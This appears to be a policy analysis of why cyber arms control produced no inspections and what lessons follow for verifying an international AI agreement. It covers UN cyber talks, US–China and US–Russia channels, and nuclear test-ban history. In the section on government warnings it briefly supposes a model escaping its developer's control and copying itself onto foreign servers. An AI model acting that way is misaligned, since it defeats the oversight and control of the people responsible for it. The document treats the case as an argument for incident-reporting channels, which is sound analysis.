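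One long dispute concerns a hacking group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. In May 2023 cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published a joint warning that the group worked for the Chinese state and had entered American critical infrastructure. China's foreign ministry dismissed this as disinformation. In reports published in 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center linked the activity to a criminal ransomware group and accused American agencies of inventing the Chinese connection to get money from Congress.

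At the OEWG on 17 February 2025, the United States condemned China for "pre-positioning" in critical infrastructure, meaning gaining access so that it could cause disruption later. China used its right of reply to ask whether the United States could promise that it had never done this to anyone. No answer to that question would have helped the other delegations judge whether China had entered American networks. The 2023 warning did contain technical details that network operators could look for in their own systems, but such details are much more useful for confirming an intrusion than for identifying the government that ordered it. Most of the states in the room had little basis for judging the accusation except which country they trusted more.

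The second OEWG did not make such disputes easier to settle. According to The Strategist, China sidelined proposals to make states more accountable, and negotiators removed a draft paragraph suggesting that states are responsible for proxies operating from their territory. In May 2025, Marconi and Greco found no mechanism for holding states accountable for harmful actions in cyberspace.

The parties to an AI agreement could settle some of these points before one accuses another of a breach. For the rule that requires safety tests above a training threshold, they could list the evidence that counts, such as electricity records, chip counts and computer logs, and set a deadline for explaining gaps. They could also decide whether secret intelligence can help prove a breach or only trigger an inquiry. A technical team could then report that a data centre had used 20,000 chips for 58 days on an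 undeclared job, without saying whether the government had ordered it, known about it or been deceived by a company. The institution chosen by the parties would decide separately who was to blame. Attribution should be easier than in the cyber case because a data centre has an address and an owner, although a foreign customer may have rented the chips. But the team would still need access to the records, and probably to the building.

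## Why did the cyber talks produce no inspections?

None of the UN reports on cyberspace gives anyone the right to enter a building or examine a computer in another state. This is partly because the methods inspectors use on nuclear and chemical weapons work badly on software. The other reason is political. Russia and the United States both had plans for how states should behave online, but neither offered to let foreigners check its own cyber forces.

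### What inspectors would have to find

A cyber weapon typically has three components, as Roguski explains in *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons* (2021). The first carries the code to its target, for example in an email attachment. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, reached the Natanz plant on an employee's USB stick. The second component, the exploit, uses a vulnerability, usually a flaw in the target's software or hardware. The third, the payload, does what the attacker wants, such as copying or destroying files. Attackers often adapt the code to a single target, so there is no standard model for a treaty to list.

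*Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) compares such code with the nuclear, chemical and biological materials that treaties already cover. IAEA inspectors can count equipment at nuclear sites, install cameras, seal machinery and take samples. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants under an annex that specifies who may take samples and how laboratories analyse them. The paper identifies four kinds of limit that such regimes check, all of which work best on physical objects.

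| What the treaty limits | How inspectors check it | What goes wrong with cyber tools |
|---|---|---|
| Where items may be | Visits, aerial and satellite photographs | Code can sit on any machine in any country and move in seconds |
| How many items a state may have | Counting and cataloguing | Anyone can copy code at almost no cost |
| A measurable property, such as how far a state enriches uranium | Measuring it against a threshold | Code has no such property, although the computers that run it use power and bandwidth |
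| Trade | Export licences and tracing of goods | Attackers use the same computers and much of the same software as everyone else |

Even an inspector who found an attack tool would have proved little. Security firms use penetration-testing software to break into clients' networks and find weaknesses, and most attackers also rely on ready-made tools. Biology has a similar problem because laboratories need dangerous agents to develop vaccines. But there inspectors can look for quantities and equipment that vaccine work would not need, while a single copy of a software tool is enough for a cyber attack. A state could also hide that copy in what looks like free space on a disk, where only someone with the right software and password would find it.

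### Why an inspection would ruin the weapon

Inspecting an exploit can make it useless, unlike counting a missile, because its value depends on the victim not knowing about the flaw. Suppose a government has found a vulnerability in the software that runs a rival's power grid. If the rival's inspectors read the exploit, the rival's engineers can repair the software, and the government loses its weapon by complying with the inspection. It may also lose a way of spying on the rival, since intelligence agencies and police use the same flaws.

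Governments have resisted much smaller disclosures for this reason. Roguski notes that even states with a policy of reporting vulnerabilities to software makers report only about 90 per cent of those they find, and presumably keep the rest for national security. In 2017 the White House cybersecurity coordinator described calls for immediate disclosure as "tantamount to unilateral disarmament".

The search would also have no clear limits. Treaties can name the factories and bases where a country keeps missiles, but code could be on any government computer. Roguski concludes that inspectors would need access to the entire government network, "which no state would accept". That access would expose diplomatic messages, personal records and the network's defences, which the inspectors' governments could use to plan an attack. A narrower search would be easier to accept but would leave a cheating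 state many places to hide code.

Negotiators would also struggle to agree on a fair limit. *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements* (Borghard and Lonergan) lists four reasons why traditional arms control does not fit cyberspace, the first being that states' relative strength is difficult to measure. Two countries would find it harder to agree to be equally good at hacking than to agree to keep 1,000 warheads each.

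### What ten experts said

In *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (2023), Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter examined whether specialists see the same obstacles as those found in the academic literature. In December 2021 and January 2022, they interviewed ten people from Germany, Switzerland and the United States who worked in academia or policymaking. They then sorted passages from the transcripts into 19 categories, 13 taken from the literature and six added as they read. The study also appears in Reinhold's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (2023).

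The experts interviewed mentioned political obstacles and the lack of a definition of "cyberweapon" much more often than anything else. More than half mentioned the definition, and some doubted that the term was meaningful at all. On verification, one expert contrasted a military chemical programme, which may need to produce thousands of tons of agent, with a cyber programme, which "could literally be one laptop". Another concern raised in the interviews was that inspectors might see a state's cyber defences and misuse what they learned.

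These counts do not show that verification is the smaller problem, because the experts tended to mention politics and definitions when asked about the main challenges, and verification when discussing how an agreement would work. Verification also affects the politics, because a government that expects others to cheat undetected has less reason to want a treaty. The study includes nobody from Russia or China, so it is better evidence of what Western specialists consider feasible than of what those governments would refuse. The interviews took place just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which has probably made cooperation harder.

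The researchers conclude that states should prohibit certain actions rather than the tools used to carry them out. Pleil gives the reason in Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach*, writing that experts see no chance for verification "because of the high level of intrusion that would be required". A ban on attacking hospitals, for instance, would not require anyone to define a cyber weapon or search for one, but somebody would still have to establish who had attacked the hospital. The proposal therefore avoids the problem of inspection but depends entirely on attribution. One of the experts pointed out that verification in this area would require "a globally recognized attribution mechanism", which states had already failed to create.

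### Does cyber arms control conflict with sovereignty?

In *Keep Dreaming*, Burgers and Robinson (2018) argue that cyber arms control would conflict "with both sovereignty and legitimate peaceful development efforts". They discuss development in much more detail than sovereignty. A modern economy needs people who understand how software fails, and research into those failures helps both attackers and defenders. For example, when Apple releases a security update for its phones, researchers compare the new code with the old to find the flaw Apple fixed. Anyone who hasn't installed the update is then easier to attack. Burgers and Robinson think no country would accept limits on this kind of expertise.

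Burgers and Robinson also doubt that governments could enforce limits on the spread of cyber weapons. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, and opponents of the restrictions published the code in a book and printed it on T-shirts. Stopping the spread of cyber weapons would mean stopping the spread of knowledge about vulnerabilities. That would require mass censorship, which Burgers and Robinson associate with authoritarian states.

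These arguments don't quite show a conflict with sovereignty, since states could consent to such limits, as they do in any arms control treaty. The stronger ones concern particular interests that the word "sovereignty" covers. The argument about expertise is mostly about technological independence, since a country that could not study attacks would depend on others for its defence. The argument about censorship concerns control of information, though a regime that policed the circulation of code might suit Russia or China better than the United States.

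Burgers and Robinson also argue that any country could cheat because nobody can attribute attacks accurately. This claim was too strong even in 2018, when private investigators had already reached well-supported conclusions in many cases. The argument is better when applied to weapons that a state has built but not yet used, because they have no victim and therefore leave no evidence to investigate.

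### Could states verify something smaller?

Some researchers reply that the sceptics ask for too much at once. *How Can Arms Control and Disarmament Contribute to a Secure Cyberspace* (2022), from the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, points out that comprehensive arms control agreements were also out of reach at first, and that limited steps led to them over time. It accepts that states cannot simply transfer existing solutions to cyberspace, and that progress depends mainly on whether the United States, China and Russia can agree on common goals.

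Reinhold and Reuter think thresholds are the method that transfers best, and suggest measuring computers and networks instead of looking for forbidden code. An observer could record a facility's electricity use, cooling, network capacity, connections to other networks and number of maintenance staff. None of this requires changes to the equipment, and data centres already log much of it. These figures would be most useful for noticing a new facility or a sudden expansion. Reinhold and Reuter cite the American security firm Mandiant, which in 2013 used evidence of expanding network capacity to support its conclusion that a Chinese army unit was hacking American companies.

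A more intrusive option is to log metadata, meaning which addresses exchanged data, when and how much, but not the contents. To protect the host's secrets, the system could shorten each address so that it identified a network but not a particular machine. Because the host might still alter the records before anyone saw them, Reinhold and Reuter propose a chain of digitally signed entries, each dependent on the ones before it, so that changing one would invalidate everything after it. With fuller inspection of the traffic, software could also recognise attacks that use known vulnerabilities, although it would miss attacks that use new ones, and attackers could disguise their use of known ones.

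These measures could support a rule about large facilities, but they could not show that a state has no cyber weapons. A bank and a military hacking unit may use similar amounts of power, and the unit could launch its attack through someone else's network. Thresholds also go out of date as chips improve. Reinhold and Reuter give the example of a 10-kilowatt limit on a facility, which would allow much more computing after a few years.

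Other proposals concentrate on vulnerabilities. Reinhold's thesis proposes ExTRUST, a system that would help states jointly reduce their stockpiles of exploits without revealing the contents. Schulze, in *The state of cyber arms control*, finds that verification and a lack of political will are major obstacles to copying older treaties. He suggests an international version of the vulnerabilities equities process, which the US government uses to decide whether to report a flaw or keep it secret. Both ideas would reduce the danger that inspecting a weapon makes it useless, but other states still couldn't tell whether a government had submitted everything it held. The US process is also a discouraging precedent, because leaked documents from 2017 showed, according to Burgers and Robinson, that the agencies at its centre had sometimes ignored it.

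### What Russia and the United States offered

An earlier Russian draft convention, from 2011, would have given inspectors little to check. Interkomitet's *Concept of a Convention on International Information Security* reproduces the text. Each party would have determined its own "military potential in the information space" by national procedures, while taking account of others' security. States would have promised not to seek dominance, but the draft did not specify what number or type of capability would break that promise.

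The 2023 version mentions verification but not inspectors. It also lists as a threat the use of "information resources" under another state's jurisdiction without approval from that state's authorities. Inspectors who wanted to examine a network remotely would therefore need the host's permission, unless the treaty gave it in advance. Russian policy has gone further in one respect, as a passage quoted in Olejnik's *Updated Russian technology policy relating to cybersecurity* supports an international mechanism to monitor the use of digital technology. The mechanism's stated purposes are to prevent extremism and interference in states' internal affairs, so it would probably monitor what people publish at least as closely as military activity.

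The United States argued that nobody knew how to verify a ban on cyber weapons. Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, set out this position in *International Security in Cyberspace* (October 2020). He argued that any definition of a cyber weapon would either prohibit technology that civilians need or miss whole categories of weapons, and that "no intelligible scheme for verifying such a prohibition has ever been devised". He had first written this about weapons in space. He wrote that the United States "has long rejected" traditional arms control for offensive cyber capabilities. He also shared the Western suspicion that Russia and China wanted a treaty to justify censorship.

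Ford had good technical reasons for rejecting a general ban, but the voluntary norms he preferred were no easier to verify. He valued them partly because they define irresponsible behaviour, which allows states to punish it. In practice the United States would rely on its own intelligence to decide who had misbehaved. That works for a country with large intelligence agencies but gives a weaker country no way to check US behaviour.

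Neither Russia nor the United States proposed inspections of its own military networks or intelligence agencies. Russia proposed binding rules and the United States proposed voluntary ones, but foreigners would have learned almost nothing new about the proposing state's operations under either. Nobody offered limited, reciprocal inspections, so the talks provide little evidence of how either government would have responded to such an offer.

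### Surveys and checklists

States accepted questionnaires more readily than inspections. The first OEWG's 2021 report encouraged governments to survey their own efforts to put the norms into practice, and UNIDIR provides an online form for this. In 2024 the second OEWG attached a voluntary checklist of practical actions to its annual report. A government can use these tools to record, for example, that it has decided which infrastructure is critical or has set up an emergency response team.

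When states fill in a form about their cyber policies, their answers can help them find gaps in their own defences and help others decide where to offer assistance. The answers reveal less about restraint, because a state can truthfully report that it has a policy against attacking power grids while one of its agencies is inside a neighbour's grid. Nobody is assigned to check the answers against independent evidence, and a state can leave the form blank.

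States disagreed even about this. At the second OEWG's last session in July 2025, Russia and some of its allies opposed parts of the text on implementing the norms and pressed for legally binding obligations, according to Digital Watch, a website that follows digital diplomacy. In a separate summary, Digital Watch reported that France, the United States, Estonia and New Zealand wanted to delete paragraphs that emphasised developing new norms, which they considered premature and burdensome. The United Nations report that states adopted repeated an older compromise by reaffirming the eleven norms and recognising that states could develop additional ones over time.

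The dispute was partly about accountability. Western governments had several accusations to make about broken norms, which they could pursue if the existing norms were sufficient. Russia could argue that a treaty had to be written first if the rules were still incomplete. But Western governments were not asking for outside verification either. Requiring states to complete the checklist would have made them describe their policies, without letting anyone test whether states followed them.

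### When may foreign police obtain data from abroad?

States came closest to arguing about inspections in separate talks on cybercrime. Police often need evidence stored in another country and have to know whether they may obtain it without that country's permission.

Article 32(b) of the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention gives police limited access to data stored abroad. Suppose a fraud victim in France lets French police read her email, stored on a server in Japan. Both countries belong to the convention, so the police may open the messages from France without asking the Japanese government. Her consent must be lawful and voluntary, and the article gives the police no right to break into the server.

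According to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, Russia objected to one provision of the convention because it believed the provision undermined a state's power to control access to evidence on its territory. In Russia's view, a private person's consent could not replace the government's. China takes the same approach in its data security initiative. By Lawfare's count, 83 countries have nevertheless signed on to the convention, so many governments can tolerate a narrow exception to territorial control.

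Russia started the process that led to its alternative, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, with a General Assembly resolution in December 2019. Just Security reports that even the convention's long official title is a compromise, because Russia objected to the word "cybercrime".

The convention has no counterpart to Article 32(b), and its rules on cooperation follow the same principle as its clause on sovereignty. Investigators send a request to the other country, whose authorities can order a company to preserve the data, then collect it under national law and pass it on. 24-hour contact points handle urgent cases. The other country may refuse if it believes carrying out the request would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests.

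The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force, and Russia's government plans to submit it to parliament by the end of 2026, according to Meduza. The planned additional protocol could extend cooperation to more crimes. That would give states more reasons to request evidence from each other, but local authorities would presumably still collect it.

An AI agreement could use a similar procedure when the suspect is a company. If foreign officials suspected a developer of training a model above the agreed threshold without testing it, they could ask its government to seize the company's electricity records and computer logs. Governments that reject Article 32(b) might accept this, because no foreigner would search anything on their territory. The procedure works much less well when the government ordered the training or wants its leading company to stay ahead. Local officials would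 then be gathering evidence against their own state, and could refuse on national security grounds.

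## Which transparency measures did states accept, and did they work?

The second OEWG agreed on measures that let each government decide what to disclose. States set up a directory of emergency contacts, encouraged training and created a permanent forum. These steps make it easier for governments to talk, but there is little evidence that they have reduced attacks. Two bilateral deals provide a better test. During a crisis, the United States used a communications link it had set up with Russia in 2013, and a security company counted Chinese intrusions before and after China promised in 2015 not to steal trade secrets.

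### How the contact directory works

The Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory opened in May 2024, after states agreed on its design in 2023. It is a restricted online list of officials whom governments can contact about a serious cyber incident. Each state that joins can name a diplomatic contact, typically in its foreign ministry, and a technical one, typically in its computer emergency response team. Joining is voluntary, and more than 100 of the UN's 193 members had done so by mid-2025.

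If hospitals in Kenya lost access to their records and investigators traced the attack to servers in Brazil, Kenya's technical contact could write to the Brazilian one the same day, without first working out whom to call. States have discussed a voluntary template for such messages, with room for a description of the incident, the help requested, an acknowledgement of receipt and a likely time for the reply. Brazil could then examine the servers and shut them down, or it could acknowledge the message and do nothing.

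UNODA sends test messages to check whether the contacts answer. Dominioni and Persi Paoli record that it also ran a first simulation exercise for them with UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union. Such tests can show that an official is reachable and knows the procedure, but not whether the official would admit to an operation by their own country's intelligence agency, or would even know about it.

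The second OEWG endorsed eight voluntary confidence-building measures. One is nominating a contact, and most of the others encourage governments to exchange views, policy papers and good practice.

States also agreed easily on capacity building, which means helping countries train staff, write laws and defend their networks. Devanny's *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?* (2025) calls it arguably the greatest tangible achievement of cyber diplomacy. It also makes the directory more useful, since a contact without a trained team can do little with a warning. But capacity building depends on money. Devanny notes that the United States and Britain are cutting their assistance, and states have still not settled how a proposed UN voluntary fund would work.

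Dominioni and Persi Paoli found that worries about interference in national affairs were most evident in the discussions of confidence-building and capacity building. This may be partly because the concrete proposals were in those areas, while nobody had proposed inspections for states to object to. Still, some governments hesitated even over measures that involved no foreign access to their networks, which suggests that more intrusive measures would be harder to agree on.

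### What did states cut from the 2025 report?

The second OEWG's final report became much shorter over several drafts overseen by its chair, the Singaporean ambassador Burhan Gafoor. According to the Stimson Center, an American think tank, several items that began as decisions or recommendations became topics for the Global Mechanism to discuss.

The chapter on international law was weakened most. *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025), by the digital rights group Global Partners Digital, compares the drafts. Gafoor had removed wording from earlier consensus reports that reaffirmed that international law applies in cyberspace, and a reference to a resolution from an October 2024 Red Cross and Red Crescent conference on protecting civilians from digital attacks in wartime. The Stimson Center describes these cuts as a concession in return for removing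 a reference to proposals for a new treaty, which the other camp wanted in the text. The earlier reports still stand, so the cuts did not change the law, but they left Western governments with less to quote in the next round.

Western governments used the consensus rule as well. An earlier draft would have given the Global Mechanism a thematic group on international law, which many African states wanted. The United States and some European states feared that supporters of a treaty would use the group to start negotiating one, and the second revision omitted the proposal.

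Negotiators also dropped a plan to adopt as an annex the voluntary checklist for carrying out the norms. The Stimson Center thinks this was probably part of a compromise over developing new norms.

Dominioni and Persi Paoli give much of the credit for the consensus to Gafoor, who moved in small steps and sent delegations guiding questions before each session. They also credit delegations that quietly looked for compromises, and UN bodies that supplied technical papers and training. UNIDIR, one of those bodies, published the study, so it had some stake in this explanation. Besides caution about sovereignty, they name two other obstacles, the wars of the period and the dispute over whether to write new rules or carry out the old ones.

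States adopted the report by 11 o'clock on the last morning, unusually early for this group. Global Partners Digital suggests a less flattering explanation, that the text may simply have been the lowest common denominator. The two explanations are compatible, because patient chairing probably helped states find out what they could all accept.

### The Global Mechanism's first year

The Global Mechanism runs in five-year cycles, each made up of two two-year phases and then a review conference. Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) describes two week-long meetings a year, one for the full membership and one for two thematic groups. Only the full membership can make decisions, and it does so by consensus.

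At the organisational session on 30–31 March 2026, states elected El Salvador as chair for two years. Russia complained that UNODA alone had guided the choice of El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López. Most of the later arguments were about who would lead the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. López proposed to hold consultations and then appoint two co-facilitators for each group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The EU, Egypt, Nigeria, Senegal and many others agreed. Russia, supported by China, Iran, Belarus, Nicaragua and Cuba, wanted all member states to approve the names by consensus.

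The objectors' arguments had some substance. Iran recalled that an early draft of the founding text had let the chair appoint the facilitators and that negotiators had deliberately removed that provision. However, they had not banned such appointments. Russia pointed out that developed countries make up less than a fifth of the UN's members but would get half of the posts.

López went ahead despite objections in the room. By July she had confirmed Australia and Egypt for the group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands for the group on capacity building. According to UNIDIR, many delegations welcomed the choice. Apparently, a chair can sometimes act without unanimity, as long as no formal vote or decision is needed.

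Outside experts have found it harder to take part. Companies, universities and campaign groups must apply to attend, and a single government can block an applicant. During the second OEWG, governments did not have to explain their objections, and applicants could not challenge them. Canada and its partners read the 2025 agreement as allowing states to nominate experts to brief the thematic groups, while Russia wants member states to approve each invitation. In July, governments again objected to several applicants. Defenders of these objections argued that the rules allow them and that they keep the discussions from becoming politicised.

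When states adopt an agreement, the need for consensus protects each state from rules it has not accepted. A state can later use that same requirement to delay work it has already approved. Private companies run most networks and do much of the work of investigating attacks, so delegates lose a lot of knowledge when they exclude them. An AI agreement would have the same problem if a government under suspicion could keep the engineers best able to read a data centre's logs off a technical panel.

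The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. López sent delegations guiding questions in mid-November and has arranged a pool of experts, but delegations cannot take decisions at those meetings.

### The link between Washington and Moscow

Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed in June 2013 to set up three channels for communicating about cyber issues. The two countries' computer emergency response teams would exchange technical data about malicious software. Their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which were staffed around the clock and had exchanged arms control notifications since the late 1980s, would relay questions about cyber incidents. A secure telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

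On 31 October 2016, about a week before the US presidential election, the Obama administration sent a warning about election interference through the risk reduction centres. American press reports described it as the first use of the link for a major cyber incident. The link worked in the sense that the message arrived.

Its effect on Russia is much harder to judge. Obama had already warned Putin in person in September, and in December he said his government had seen no further tampering with the election process after that conversation. But WikiLeaks kept publishing stolen Democratic emails until the election. Russia may have left the voting systems alone because of the warnings, or may never have planned to disrupt them.

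The messages did not settle who was responsible either, because Russia denied interfering. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said in 2019 that Russia had offered to publish the exchange and that the United States had refused. In April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Russian Security Council official said that the United States had withdrawn from later cyber talks between the two countries and closed the channel used for them. Rivals can exchange messages over a hotline, but they may close it when relations are worst.

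### China's promise not to steal trade secrets

Obama and Xi Jinping announced the deal on trade secrets at a summit in September 2015. They also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline for problems with requests for help. Neither government gained the right to check what the other was doing.

Outsiders could check part of it anyway, because security companies were already watching the victims' networks. FireEye, an American company, reported in June 2016 on 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. The number of networks they were breaking into had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

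According to FireEye, this large fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the deal. The United States had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in May 2014. In 2015 it created a legal basis for sanctions against hackers, and in the weeks before the summit it was openly considering sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi was also reorganising the army and fighting corruption in it, which would have made it riskier for officers to steal secrets on the side. FireEye pointed to a mixture of these causes.

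The count may also exaggerate the fall, since FireEye could include only the intrusions it detected. A move to fewer, more careful operations would look much like restraint. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven technology and pharmaceutical companies within about three weeks of the deal, starting the day after it was announced.

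The low numbers of May 2016 are hard to reconcile with Lewis's view that the deal collapsed within months, at least if he means that large-scale theft resumed at once. The deal had clearly broken down by late 2018. That November, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December, American prosecutors charged two men with stealing data from technology companies and their clients for China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation.

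The change from army hackers to the ministry illustrates a wider problem with such promises, which is that diplomats may negotiate them in good faith while an intelligence agency carries on hacking. Devanny quotes the security researcher Dave Aitel, who wrote that "every government disagrees internally" about restraining cyber operations.

Pressure from the United States and changes inside China probably did more than the promise itself. But the promise was also a product of that pressure, so nobody can separate the effects of the two cleanly. The promise did give American officials a specific commitment to cite when they later accused China.

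### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. The talks did not continue after the administration in Washington changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart them in May 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks while incidents with frontier systems were increasing.

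China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first exchange on AI during their latest round of trade negotiations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, each government published its own version of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes the main passages from both.

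| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement does not use it. The choice of term probably matters little in a diplomatic announcement, but it could matter in an alert procedure, because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. An official who understood the term that way might not report a break-in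 by an ordinary commercial model.

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted in September that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By 17 November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

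Some people on the Chinese side wanted the November round to deal with this. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, which had spoken to someone close to the Chinese negotiators. The commentary proposed that the governments agree on a definition of a major risk and settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if one of them failed to report. Penalties for failing to report would make reporting mandatory rather than voluntary, but this was a commentator's proposal, not an official Chinese offer.

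In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His account there includes no mention of a separate round of the dialogue or the opening of the channel.

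There seems to be no public confirmation that the November round took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. The governments may count the Shenzhen conversation as the round, may have met without announcing it, or may have let the date pass. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

It is also unclear which ministry is in charge in Beijing. When a reporter asked in October for the date of the dialogue and whether senior officials would attend, China's Foreign Ministry referred the question to "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn. Trade officials can negotiate a channel, but someone with technical knowledge and access to the leadership has to answer it, even at night. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the ministry's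 spokesman had already described the UN as the main channel for governing AI, so the bilateral talks are not China's only venue.

### When would a government send a warning?

If an American company lost control of a model and it started copying itself onto servers in China, Washington would have good reasons to warn Beijing. Chinese officials might otherwise mistake the activity for a deliberate attack, and Chinese network operators could help to stop it. Beijing could check the warning by examining its own servers, so in this case a channel with no built-in verification could prevent a serious crisis.

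It would do much less about a company that secretly trains a model above an agreed threshold without the required safety tests, because the company's government may not know about the training, or may approve of it and have no reason to report it. Even after an accident, a government may stay silent because a full report would reveal a military project or embarrass its leading company.

The absence of warnings is therefore weak evidence. In an illustrative case, an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival is hiding its incidents. An honest rival has an 80 per cent chance of having nothing to report in a year, while a dishonest one never reports anything. A year without a message should then raise the observer's estimate of the chance of concealment only slightly, to about 56 per cent.

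Governments could make it less risky to give honest warnings. The sixth GGE advised that a state could acknowledge a notification without accepting the allegations in it, and an AI agreement could similarly provide that an alert is not an admission of fault. The agreement could also set deadlines and define incidents by their observable effects, such as a model running on computers that its developer did not authorise. Officials would then have fewer excuses for delay, though they could still conceal an incident that left no trace abroad.

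A duty to declare large training runs in advance would give other governments more to check. If a developer declared that it would use 20,000 chips at a named site for 58 days, other governments could compare the declaration with what they observed of the building and its power supply. They would still have to find any undeclared sites.

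## When have states that guard their sovereignty let foreign inspectors in?

Early in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States and Britain asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty they signed that August provides for no inspections and leaves underground tests legal. Since then, Moscow and Washington have both admitted foreign inspectors to much more sensitive places, and China has shown American officials files that it used to treat as possible state secrets.

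### Three inspections or seven

An underground nuclear test shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and the seismographs of the time could not always tell the two apart. Inspectors would therefore have visited the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Americans first wanted about 20 visits a year. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace this figure to the idea of sampling 20 per cent of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union, which implies about 100 tremors a year. Suppose ten of those 100 had been secret tests and inspectors had picked sites at random. Twenty visits would have had a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one test, seven visits 53 per cent and three visits 27 per cent. (Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first, so these figures are only illustrative.)

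*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both sides' numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. No calculation could show that a 53 per cent risk would deter a government but a 27 per cent risk would not. The United States had treated eight to ten visits as sufficient before it asked for seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

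The Soviet limit of three inspections reflected a fear of exposure. Khrushchev often said that any more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's summary of its records of the talks (*Summary of Print Volume VII*). In his memoirs he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspections partly for opening Soviet society to outside observers. Kennedy told Khrushchev he was not sure he fully understood why inspections were so difficult for him.

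The negotiators also mishandled the number of inspections. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean discussed it with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets came away believing that Washington would accept two to four visits, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev then wanted to settle the quota before the procedures. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, replied in a letter reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) that they could hardly agree on a number until they knew how inspectors would work. Their objection was reasonable, because a visit that lets inspectors drill for samples is worth more than one that only lets them look around.

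On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which they could accept without inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground for decades.

### How an inspection can reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain such failures with a model in which one state could secretly build a weapon and another wants to check that it does not. An agreement would spare both states the cost of an arms race, but it has to meet two requirements.

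The first is that cheating must be risky enough to deter. In simplified notation, the state that could cheat will comply if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds within one period, after which everyone knows about it, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates, which the cheater can lose, G is what the cheater would gain from having the weapon, k is the cost of building it, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from exposure, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating. If λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, the expected profit from cheating is 5, and monitoring deters cheating only if τ is at least 0.44.

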